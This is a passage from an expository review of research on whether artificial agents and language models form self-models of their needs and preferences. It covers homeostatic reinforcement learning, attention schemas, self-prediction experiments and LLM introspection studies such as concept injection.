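Most agents built with this sort of reward don't forecast their needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that most earlier studies used model-free learning, which gives the agent no explicit model of how its internal state changes. The agent learns which action suits each combination of bodily state and surroundings. It may learn to set off for food before it is very hungry, because doing so has earned more reward, but it doesn't have to represent its future hunger to do this.

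In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints in this way. It needed two nutrients, which it got from red and blue balls of food. Each nutrient level had a set point of 0, and the animal died if either went above 1 or below −1. In the simplest version, a ball raised one level by 0.1, and the animal used up that amount in about 33 seconds. The reward was based on the fall in drive, with small penalties for bad posture and for effort.

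The simulated animal had to learn both how to walk and what to eat from this reward. Yoshida and colleagues compared its diet with those of real animals. When the only food available has the wrong balance of nutrients, some species eat too much of one nutrient to get more of the other, while others compromise differently. The simulated animal reproduced three of these patterns when the researchers changed its metabolism. It regulated two competing needs for up to 50 simulated minutes, but the network that moved its joints received only its current levels and information about its posture and surroundings.

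Other designs add needs without adding forecasts:

- In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a motivational signal rises as the agent's battery runs down and as time passes. The signal depends on the present battery level, so it works like hunger in a rat at level two.
- *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (2024) describes an artificial agent modelled on desert lizards, which regulates its temperature by moving to suitable places.
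- In *Need is All You Need*, a neural network classifies handwritten digits that can raise or lower its own learning rate. Recognising the digits correctly helps the network regulate itself, but doesn't require it to predict what it will need later.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin also cite work applying homeostatic learning to real-world systems. A physical body makes the needs less artificial, because a robot with an empty battery stops, but having a body doesn't affect whether the robot predicts those needs.

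### Agents that look ahead

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own bodily state. The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with two sources of food and two of water. Its food and water levels fall by one unit at every step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Before each move, it considers every possible sequence of three actions, predicts how each would change these levels, and favours the sequences that keep them near full.

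The researchers were studying attention. The agent's bodily senses are unreliable, and it can sharpen one only by making the others worse. One version sensed each level correctly 65 per cent of the time. A second version identified its most urgent need at each step and sensed that level correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the others only about 57 per cent of the time. Across 11 layouts, the second version survived to the end of 41.4 per cent of its 60-step trials, compared with 19.9 per cent for the first. A third version, which sharpened its sense of its least urgent need, did worse than both.

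Both of the main versions planned three steps ahead, so comparing their survival doesn't test whether forecasting helped. Planning further ahead seemed to help in one layout, where the agent with evenly spread attention and an accurate map failed when it planned three steps ahead but survived when it planned four. The extra step didn't help when the agent had to learn the map itself. The four-step results come from only one run of ten trials, so they are at most weak evidence.

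When this agent evaluates eating three steps ahead, it uses the hunger it predicts for that moment, which is a limited form of level three. Grimbly and colleagues supplied the model of how its body changes, but the agent had to learn what its senses meant and where things were. It also could not pass the storing test unless the next day came within three steps.

In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), Hayes asked whether something similar could develop through training. Neural networks controlled agents that collected food, avoided threats and managed their energy on a grid of 49 squares. Hayes used the networks' internal activity early in a trial to predict whether the agent would collect all the food safely and efficiently. The best predictions scored 0.802 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hayes could also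 tell from this activity whether the agent was low on energy, even after removing the measurements that directly concerned energy.

These results show that the networks carry information about an agent's present energy and prospects, but not that the agent predicts its own needs. A doctor might predict from a runner's pulse whether she will finish a race, but the runner doesn't use her pulse as a forecast. Hayes also disrupted parts of the networks and found changes in behaviour, which suggests that some of this activity helps control the agent. Evidence of self-prediction would have to show that the activity predicts the agent's future energy better than its present energy and surroundings do, and that changing the predictive part of the activity changes what the agent prepares for.

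The method that produces an agent can also lead it to prepare for a future need. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated foragers show planning strategies, including stocking, when resources are sparse. The researchers calculated the best behaviour mathematically in simple environments and used an evolutionary procedure to tune neural networks in more complex ones. Both methods take account of how well the agent does over time, so either can favour preparing for a shortage. The agent might then stock up without predicting anything, just as a jay might store food because of an inborn drive.

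*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes building agents that predict how their bodies and surroundings will change together, then use those predictions to adjust their behaviour before their internal state becomes dangerous. This would be a preference self-model if predicting a shortage of water made an agent value water more. If the prediction only made the agent more cautious in general, the agent would be predicting danger but not what it will want.

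Designers can also supply some of the information needed for level four. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent receives its own internal state and its partner's through separate inputs. The separate inputs keep the two needs distinct at the start, but the agent could treat them as two unlabelled numbers that both affect its reward. To reach level four, it would still have to represent one of the needs as its own.

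Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin suggest an agent that comes closer to the shopper. It would know how its internal state changes and what it prefers in each state, but would have to learn about its surroundings, much as people can predict when they will be hungry in an unfamiliar city. Giving it a store of food would turn this into the jay test. The designers could make the test harder by having the agent learn how its hunger changes before it can store food.

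In a program, unlike in a jay, an experimenter can also change the forecast alone. Once the agent had begun to store food, the experimenter could change its predicted level from 4 to 10 without altering its present hunger or its record of past rewards. If the agent then stopped storing food, its choice had depended on the forecast.

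## When a learning system would form a self-model unprompted

The foraging agent in the previous section could predict its hunger three steps ahead because its designers had given it a model of its body. A chatbot that describes its wants may only be repeating how people describe theirs. Endogenous self-modelling occurs when a system forms a self-model because the model helps it predict or control something, without designers supplying the model or human text describing it. If ordinary learning tends to produce such models, animals are somewhat more likely to have them, and machines may acquire them even if no one intends it.

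### The argument from prediction

Some AI researchers argue that a system will tend to model itself if it can act and has a general way of learning to predict its inputs. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. A predictive learner builds whatever internal models reduce its errors. A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, and later learns to expect cars on a street.
2. If the learner only watches, everything it has to predict comes from outside, and it needs only models of the outside world.
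3. If the learner also acts, some of what it meets next depends on what it does. An adult may be about to see the inside of a car because she has decided to go for a drive.
4. Nothing she knows about streets predicts this. To predict it, she has to model whatever in her leads to the drive, such as a plan.
5. The learning process that produced her model of cars will therefore tend to produce a model of herself too, without any special machinery.

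The same reasoning applies to thoughts. A brain might learn to predict when its own concept of a car will next become active, which sometimes happens because the person is worrying about a car they can't see.

iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, a blog post about the theory that the brain works mainly by reducing errors in its predictions, makes a similar case. An agent is one of the causes of its own sensations, so a brain that models the causes of its sensations has to model the agent as well. The self-model it describes includes the agent's body and how that body moves, which is a long way from a forecast of what the agent will want.

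How much an agent gains from modelling itself depends on how hard its actions are to predict otherwise. Suppose a cleaning robot keeps reaching a junction, where it turns into either the kitchen, which has its charger, or the hall. The average surprise at each turn, in bits, is

surprise = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability the robot's predictive network gives to the likelier turn, assuming that the network judges this probability correctly. If the robot takes each turn equally often and the network has no other information, the surprise is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. But suppose that the robot usually heads for the kitchen when its battery is low and for the hall when it isn't, and that a network that takes the battery into account predicts 90 per cent of turns. The surprise falls to 0.47 bits, so training that reduces prediction errors will favour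 a network that uses the battery level.

### Why prediction may stop short of preferences

The gain can also be tiny. If the robot turned into the kitchen 99 times out of 100 whatever its battery level, the surprise would average only 0.08 bits, and no self-model could reduce it by more than that. The network might reduce its errors more by learning about the furniture. Researchers who make the argument acknowledge that an incentive to learn something doesn't guarantee that a system will learn it.

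The incentive may also be missing, depending on what designers train the network to predict. Many artificial agents learn to predict what follows each action but take the action itself as given. The model-based agent described earlier, for example, could predict exactly what it would see in the kitchen without predicting whether it would go there.

Even a network that predicts the robot's turns may not represent the robot's goal. It could get 90 per cent of them right with the rule "when the battery is low, the kitchen comes next". To find out whether it had learned more, an experimenter could move the charger to the hall and let the robot find it there. A network with only the rule would keep predicting the kitchen until it had made enough mistakes to unlearn the rule. One that represented the robot as seeking its charger when low on power would predict the hall straight away.

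The argument also gives no reason for the network to treat the robot as itself. Modelling the robot would improve predictions just as much for a network on a laptop that received only recordings from the robot's camera and battery. Predictive learning might therefore lead to level three, predicting what an agent will prefer, but not level four, representing the preference as one's own.

The benefit of predicting one's own thoughts is less clear. If worrying about a car doesn't lead to seeing one, predicting the worry doesn't help predict what the eyes will see. One reply is that a group of neurons has no means of distinguishing signals that began with the senses from those that began inside the brain, so it learns to predict both. Some self-modelling would then be a by-product of how brains learn, whether or not it was useful.

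### Models of bodies and attention

Robots have learned models of themselves, mostly of their bodies. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) reviews robots that learn a body schema, an internal representation of the body's parts and their positions. Some learn to distinguish themselves from their surroundings by touching themselves, others by watching themselves move. Researchers have used a star-shaped robot to study how a body schema emerges when a machine models itself continuously.

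These robots fill in the details of their body schemas from experience, but researchers generally build them to study such schemas, so the results don't show that a robot would form one unprompted. The models also leave out needs. A robot can track the position of every joint without having anything like hunger to predict, and Prescott and colleagues report that robotics has largely neglected interoception, the sensing of processes inside the body, because a robot doesn't have to breathe or digest.

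Attention is closer to preference, because what an agent attends to affects what it does next. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues propose that the brain has an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention that helps to control it. Such a model could also help people predict their own behaviour. *The attention schema theory* gives the example of a dieter who knows not to stand next to the dessert tray all night. The dieter is predicting their own choice, but they could do this by knowing that people eat what they keep looking at, without representing how much they will want the dessert.

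*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attention schema helps artificial agents cooperate. In one game, the agents lost points for every ghost that any of them could see, and in another, two agents cleaned a maze together. Liu and colleagues compared five designs, all with an attention mechanism that gave more weight to some parts of the scene than others. Four also had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In the attention-schema design, the recurrent network learned to predict the attention mechanism's output and could switch parts of the attention off.

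This design performed best in both games, but Liu and colleagues describe its advantage as marginal and their results as preliminary. They also tested a version in which the recurrent network predicted attention but could not control it. That version was not one of the two best variants, so predicting attention may help little unless the agent can also use the prediction to change its attention.

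Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether modelling one's own attention helps with judging another's. Their networks learned to sort photographs into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had an attention schema, and predicting their own attention counted for 5 per cent of their training objective. Farrell and colleagues then froze all but the final layers of each network and retrained those layers to tell genuine records of another network's attention from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

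| | Judging network has a schema | Judging network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Records come from a network with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Records come from a network without one | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Having a schema helped the judging network, but it helped much more if the records came from a network with a schema. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes more regular and so easier for others to interpret.

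A simpler possibility is that zeros in the schema networks' attention scores made scrambling easier to spot, even if self-prediction contributed nothing. Only these networks could set some of their scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this had happened. Testing networks that could set scores to zero but were not trained to predict their attention would show which explanation is right.

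The schema did not help networks sort photographs, or learn to sort a new set, so the extra parts did not simply make them better at everything. It did help in a game in which two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn, both earned

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Ten new pixels were worth 5 points if the networks' choices didn't overlap, but only 1.9 if they overlapped on one pixel. Each network therefore did better if it could predict where its partner would colour. Pairs earned an average of 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did.

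In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels during training, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the schema made a network easier to predict. If so, a self-model partly benefits the partner, which helps when the two share a reward but could hurt when they compete.

In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues argue from studies like these that self-modelling can lead to cooperation that no one programmed. But in both experiments the researchers rewarded the agents jointly, which already gave them a reason to cooperate. They also built in the attention schema. The networks without one faced the same tasks, but neither study reports whether they came to model their own attention anyway. A test of unprompted self-modelling would need to check this.

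### Becoming easier to predict

Attention is only part of what goes on inside a network. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to predict the activity of their own hidden units, the simulated neurons between input and output. The networks also had an ordinary task, such as recognising handwritten digits. Training minimised the combined error

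*w*(task) × task error + *w*(self) × average squared error in predicting own activity

For the digit-recognition task, Premakumar and colleagues set the weight on self-prediction at values from 1 to 50 and trained each version ten times. Networks that predicted themselves became simpler. The connection strengths in their final layer clustered more closely, and an estimate of how many parameters they effectively used fell, generally by more at higher self-prediction weights. They did not get better at recognising digits, and the smallest networks failed to learn the task properly when the self-prediction weight was too high.

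A network can reduce its self-prediction error without learning much about itself, because training can change the activity as well as the prediction. Suppose a hidden unit's activity is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. If the network always predicts 5, its squared error is 25. If training shrinks the unit's activity to either 0 or 1, a constant prediction of 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25, even though the network still cannot predict when the unit will be active.

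The same thing could happen with preferences. Designers who rewarded an agent for predicting which food it would choose tomorrow might end up with one that always chose peanuts. Its predictions would be perfect, but only because its tastes no longer changed. To show that the agent had self-knowledge, the designers would have to check that its choices still varied with its hunger as much as they did before this training.

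Each of Premakumar and colleagues' networks worked alone, classifying images or text, so the experiment did not test whether the networks were better at predicting others or easier for others to predict, though Normandale and colleagues describe them as both. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler networks would be easier for others to predict. Farrell and colleagues' results fit that idea, but the zeros in their attention records could also explain the results.

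### Agents that noticed their own garbled messages

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, looked for signs of self-monitoring in agents that had not been trained to predict themselves. The agents started without language and developed one through reinforcement learning. Wu and Xiao avoided language models, which might say "I" only because people do.

Two agents each had a private number, which was 0, 1 or 2, and another number called the context. At each of ten steps, an agent chose one action based on its own private number and another based on its partner's. The rule for both was

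correct action = (private number + context + step) mod 3

where mod 3 means the remainder after division by 3. At step 1, an agent with a context of 4 and a partner whose number was 2 should therefore choose action 1, because 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. It could learn its partner's number only from the partner's messages. Each message was one of seven symbols, including one for silence.

In all ten training runs, the messages came to convey mainly the sender's own number, and each pair developed its own code. Wu and Xiao also ran a test in which each agent could see its own number only at the first step. They could still identify the number from the agent's network activity at every later step. They had expected both results, given the task and the network's memory.

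They had less reason to expect the effect of adding an echo. At each step, an agent received a copy of its own previous message, with a 25 per cent chance that a random symbol had replaced it. Speaking carried a small penalty. On average, the agents spoke 11.8 percentage points more often after a corrupted echo than after a clean one (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 18.7). The difference was positive in every run, though only 1.4 points in one. The partner's rate of speaking hardly changed. Agents trained without the echo communicated about as well but did not react to corruption.

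To detect the corruption, an agent had to compare the echo with the symbol it had intended to send. Wu and Xiao could read the intended symbol from the network's activity every time, but they could read the symbol that resulted after possible corruption only 75 per cent of the time. In three runs, the agents signalled a mismatch often enough to help their partners. In five, they did so too rarely to make a measurable difference, and in two they barely reacted to a mismatch.

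Wu and Xiao argue that this goes beyond what a thermostat does, because a person sets a thermostat's target temperature, whereas the agents checked the echo against a message they had produced themselves. No part of the training objective required this comparison, so it is better evidence of endogenous self-monitoring than the experiments with attention schemas. But the researchers did a good deal to make the comparison possible. They provided the echo, corrupted it, and trained the agents in four stages, beginning with communication alone.

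The agents were modelling their messages and their private numbers. A private number was like a card in a player's hand, which affects the right move but not how much the player wants to win. Wu and Xiao also cite Immertreu and colleagues, who found that agents in virtual environments developed rudimentary models of themselves and their world as by-products of learning a task. This again suggests that some self-modelling can arise unprompted, but it doesn't show that agents model their preferences.

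### What language models have reason to learn

Developers train a language model in stages, and researchers disagree about which stages, if any, reward it for modelling itself. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people. Like the laptop network with the robot's recordings, it makes predictions that don't affect what comes next. Someone has already written the next word, so the model benefits from representing what that writer knew and wanted. Some researchers conclude that pretraining teaches models to describe inner states as people do, and that a model asked about its feelings will mostly make up something a person might say.

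Others reply that a growing share of training text comes from language models. To predict how such a passage continues, it helps to know which model wrote it, what instructions it had, and whether its answers were getting worse because the conversation was too long. Training on this text therefore rewards knowledge of language models, but only of earlier ones. A new model could apply that knowledge to itself only to the extent that it resembled them.

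The incentives change after pretraining, when the model's own words start to affect its later inputs. In one common method, the model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Some researchers think this rewards self-modelling, because a model can choose its fifth word better if it can predict how each option would affect the next thousand it writes.

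Suppose a model can do a calculation either by long multiplication, which it gets right 60 per cent of the time, or by breaking the numbers into factors, which it gets right 90 per cent of the time. If it could predict its own mistakes, it would choose factors. But reinforcement learning could also teach it to start with factors because answers that start that way earn more reward. Pigeons can learn to commit themselves to a larger reward in much the same way, without predicting that they would otherwise give in to a smaller, sooner one. It would be better evidence of self-prediction if the model succeeded on a new type of problem by avoiding a method it had done badly with on other types.

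The argument also has a social version. A chess player who spots that her opponent has missed something may play her next move quickly and casually to avoid giving it away. To do this, she has to consider how she looks to him. Training that rewards a language model for pleasing its users may likewise reward it for representing what they expect of it. This could lead to a self-model, but a language model that had learned only which answers people like would also please its users.

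Normandale and colleagues cite recent findings that large language models can monitor and adjust their attention during tasks. Even if further work confirms this, it would not show which stage of training produced this ability. To find out, researchers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on fixed text. If only the model that learned from its own outputs improved, that would support the view that acting encourages self-modelling.

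### Which training conditions are enough

A small network trained to predict its own attention or activity learns to do so to some degree, though it may partly succeed by becoming simpler. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, agents that had to exchange private information came to encode their own states without any training in self-prediction. When an unreliable echo was added, they detected errors in their own messages in all ten runs but did not reliably correct them. Wu and Xiao's results come from one simple game, and larger systems or different tasks might produce different ones.

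It is still a conjecture that an acting agent will come to model itself merely by learning to predict its inputs. Liu et al. and Farrell et al. built self-prediction into their networks, while Wu and Xiao's agents learned from rewards for coordinating. It is also a conjecture that reinforcement learning gives language models more self-knowledge than pretraining does.

There is even less evidence about preference self-models, because none of these experiments gave an agent a reason to form one. The agents' preferences were fixed, like those of the chess program in the previous section. Ghosts always carried the same points penalty, and the value of a pixel didn't fall as a network coloured more of them. The agents with internal needs do have changing preferences, but most of them learn only how to react to their present state. Nobody appears to have given an agent changing needs, trained it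 only to predict its inputs, and tested whether it learns to forecast what it will want.

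## Whether language models know their own preferences

Unlike a jay, a language model can be asked what it prefers, and it will answer fluently. The answer is weak evidence of a preference self-model, because the model may only be repeating how people describe what they like.

This can even make the statement match the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has learned from property advertisements that people like large flats. It picks the larger flat when choosing for someone, and mentions size when a user asks what matters to it in a flat. The two agree because both come from the advertisements, and the model would have given the same answer if it had never chosen a flat.

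Researchers look for privileged access, which means that a model has information about its own states that an observer with the same behavioural data would lack. They also compare a model's descriptions of its choices with its actual choices.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel ran a check of this kind in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025). He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each, always in a new conversation. They named the octopus 37 times out of 40, and Gemini named the dolphin the other three times. He then started 12 new conversations by asking for their *second*-favourite animal, and in 11 the models again named the octopus. When he then asked for their favourite, they mostly chose crows or ravens.

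In ten of these conversations, the octopus had come second. Schwitzgebel asked the models whether they would have chosen the octopus if he had begun by asking for their favourite. All said no or probably not. He also asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite. Grok and ChatGPT said never or almost never, Claude's estimates ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, and Gemini's were 0 and 30 per cent. In the first set of conversations, Gemini had named it 70 per cent of the time and the other three every time.

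A model that has just ranked the octopus second has to rank something else first to stay consistent. It then seems to treat that answer as a lasting preference, much as the shopper who has just had lunch assumes she won't be hungry tomorrow. The test is small and informal, but the errors are too large to be due to chance.

It also raises the question of what "you" refers to, which does not come up with jays. Schwitzgebel considers David Chalmers's suggestion that a user of a language model may be talking to the conversation itself, rather than to the program behind it. On that view, asking for a second favourite first might create a speaker who really likes crows best. Schwitzgebel replies that such a speaker should have said that if he had asked a different question first, it would not have existed and another speaker would have preferred octopuses.

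### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of privileged access to give a positive result. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model might be asked whether it would give an even or an odd number if it had to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The researchers then asked it to continue the sequence in a separate conversation and compared the answer with the prediction. The models could not write out any reasoning before predicting.

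At first the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, meaning they trained the finished models further on a specific set of examples. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

This improvement alone doesn't show privileged access, because anyone who studied 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers would get better at predicting it. So the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself, and the model still predicted its behaviour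 accurately.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. A model could work out internally what number it would give, then report whether that number is even. A person can do the same with a menu by imagining the waiter at the table and noticing what they are about to order. They would predict their choice correctly without knowing anything general about their tastes. Self-simulation would also explain why the models did well with short answers but struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, which are too long to work out in advance.

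### Preferences that only the choices reveal

A model that can predict its choice may still be unable to say what determines it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving models preferences that no human text could have supplied. They invented 100 agents, mostly named after well-known characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The agent always chose the option with the higher score:

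score = Σ weight × value of the attribute

As an invented example, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and natural light a weight of 40, and the other three attributes make no difference. Each attribute's value runs from 0 to 1. Flat A has high ceilings (0.9) and some light (0.5), so it scores −72 + 20 = −52. Flat B has low ceilings (0.2) and less light (0.3), so it scores −16 + 12 = −4, and Macbeth chooses Flat B.

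The experiment went as follows:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 of each agent's choices. These examples showed the options and the choice, but never the weights.
2. The models made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent. From these, the researchers estimated the weights that the models were actually using. They correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
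3. In separate conversations, the models looked at two options and reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they would choose.

The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices. For the last row, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half.

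| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have based their answers on what people usually say about flats, because Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them. Random weights therefore serve the same purpose in tests of language models as untasted mixtures do in tests of apes. The separate conversations also prevented the models from inferring the weights from their earlier choices.

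With a correlation of 0.54, the models' reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. After practice, though, the correlation came close to the best that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people, which is about 0.80.

The practice may have taught the models to detect their own preferences better, or it may have taught them how to use the scale, for example that a strong dislike should get −90 rather than a low positive number. Practice also improved the models' reports for 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But random weights did not set these agents' preferences, so a model could use the same common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would like in both its choices and its reports.

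The preferences in this experiment also belonged to characters the model was playing. The model could correctly report Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings without any sense that the dislike was its own, just as an actor can know what Macbeth wants without sharing those wants.

Plunkett and colleagues also point out that the models may not have been observing their decisions at all. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also have made it tend to state that Macbeth dislikes high ones. The model would then be retrieving a stored fact, just as the shopper can tell a friend that she prefers lamb to fish while thinking about something else.

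### Whether reports and choices share a mechanism

If the stored fact were separate from whatever determines the choices, the report could be right without depending on the choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of this separation inside the models. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the model's layers, instead of retraining each whole model.

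Even before this training, most of the models' reports matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both, as in the example of the property advertisements. When the preferences were random, the largest model learned to follow them before it could report its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to make reports.

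The model therefore had the preferences well before it could report them. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. In two of them, the reports tended to be the opposite of the choices. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this.

The difference seems to depend on where a model stores its preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter one layer after another, the later version of the model relied on layers five or six places earlier than the version that reported badly. They suggest that the machinery for putting information into words can only use what is available by the time processing reaches it. In a further experiment that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported poorly when the adapter covered all 40 of its layers, but much better when it covered only the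 first 10, 15 or 20.

Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats had a similar problem, because whatever controlled their lever pressing could not use how their bodies responded to a dry pellet.

To find out whether reports and choices use the same information, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was built on the early version of the model and the other on the later version. Both chose accurately, but only the one built on the later version reported the preferences well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference,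 0.16 to 0.36).

They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

These results make it less likely that training gives a model two unrelated habits, choosing low ceilings and talking about them. They do not show that the model monitors its decisions. The process that reports Macbeth's weight for ceilings and the process that chooses his flat could both read that weight from the same place, so the report could be accurate even if the model never observed the choice being made. The model would still be retrieving a stored fact, but that fact would be the one that determines its choices. Atkinson and colleagues count this as introspection because their definition requires only that a report be accurate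 and arise from the process it describes.

The similarity measure distinguishes groups of adapters better than individual ones. Some adapters produced accurate reports despite low similarity scores, possibly by some other means. The preferences were also unusually simple, since real ones can rarely be reduced to a sum of five numbers.

### What an outsider could work out

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. A report can fail this test even if it depends on an internal state. Their example is an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can then say correctly whether he has a fever, and his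 answer depends on the state of his body, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They applied this requirement to a model's own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged its temperature from the result, which they accepted as a simple kind of introspection. Song and colleagues asked four models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one. The models judged other models' sentences about as accurately as their own, and did no better than guessing in either case.

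Temperature is a hard test because the setting takes effect only after the network has calculated how likely each word is. The network may have no trace of the setting to detect, whereas a preference has to affect the calculation. The models' failure is therefore weak evidence about whether they know their preferences. It does show how a model can appear to report an internal state when it is judging the style of a sentence.

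Song and colleagues also studied how models judge language. Atkinson and colleagues summarise the study as finding that models predicted themselves better largely because similar models tend to predict one another well. In Binder and colleagues' study, Llama may have predicted itself better than GPT-4o did because no other model resembles it as closely. To test this, researchers would need to compare a model with a near-copy trained to differ only in the behaviour being predicted.

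Plunkett and colleagues did not compare their models with an outside observer. Given the 50 training choices for Macbeth, an observer using the researchers' statistical method could probably estimate his weights more accurately than the models reported them. The reports show that information had passed from the models' choices to their descriptions, but not that only the models had access to it.

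Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that outsiders could match the models in two other experiments. In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues had given Llama sentences describing good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves it or hates it. The sentences were labelled according to Llama's own internal activity, and Llama learned to predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the representations of the words before Llama had processed them. It predicted one kind of label at least as well as Llama did. For another kind, they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

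In the second experiment, a prompt contradicted what a model had learned, for instance by stating that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three labels described the strength of its original belief. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that was given only the two key terms, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time, without access to the conflict inside the model.

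Singh and colleagues add a second requirement, that a system must represent its internal states *as* its own instead of merely responding to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might always be right, but it would not be monitoring anything in the sense they intend. Carruthers and Williams raise much the same objection about macaques that skip hard questions, and Singh and colleagues cite the debate about animals as a precedent. Their requirement concerns level four, and a model that failed it could still predict its preferences accurately.

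### Injected thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a state that nobody could guess from the prompt by adding it directly to their internal activity. He recorded a model's activity when it was about to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered.

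Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept writing about dust.

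The injections might also have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. To check, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose right answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. Models that had only been pretrained correctly reported injections no more often than they reported ones that hadn't happened, so later training appears to matter for this ability.

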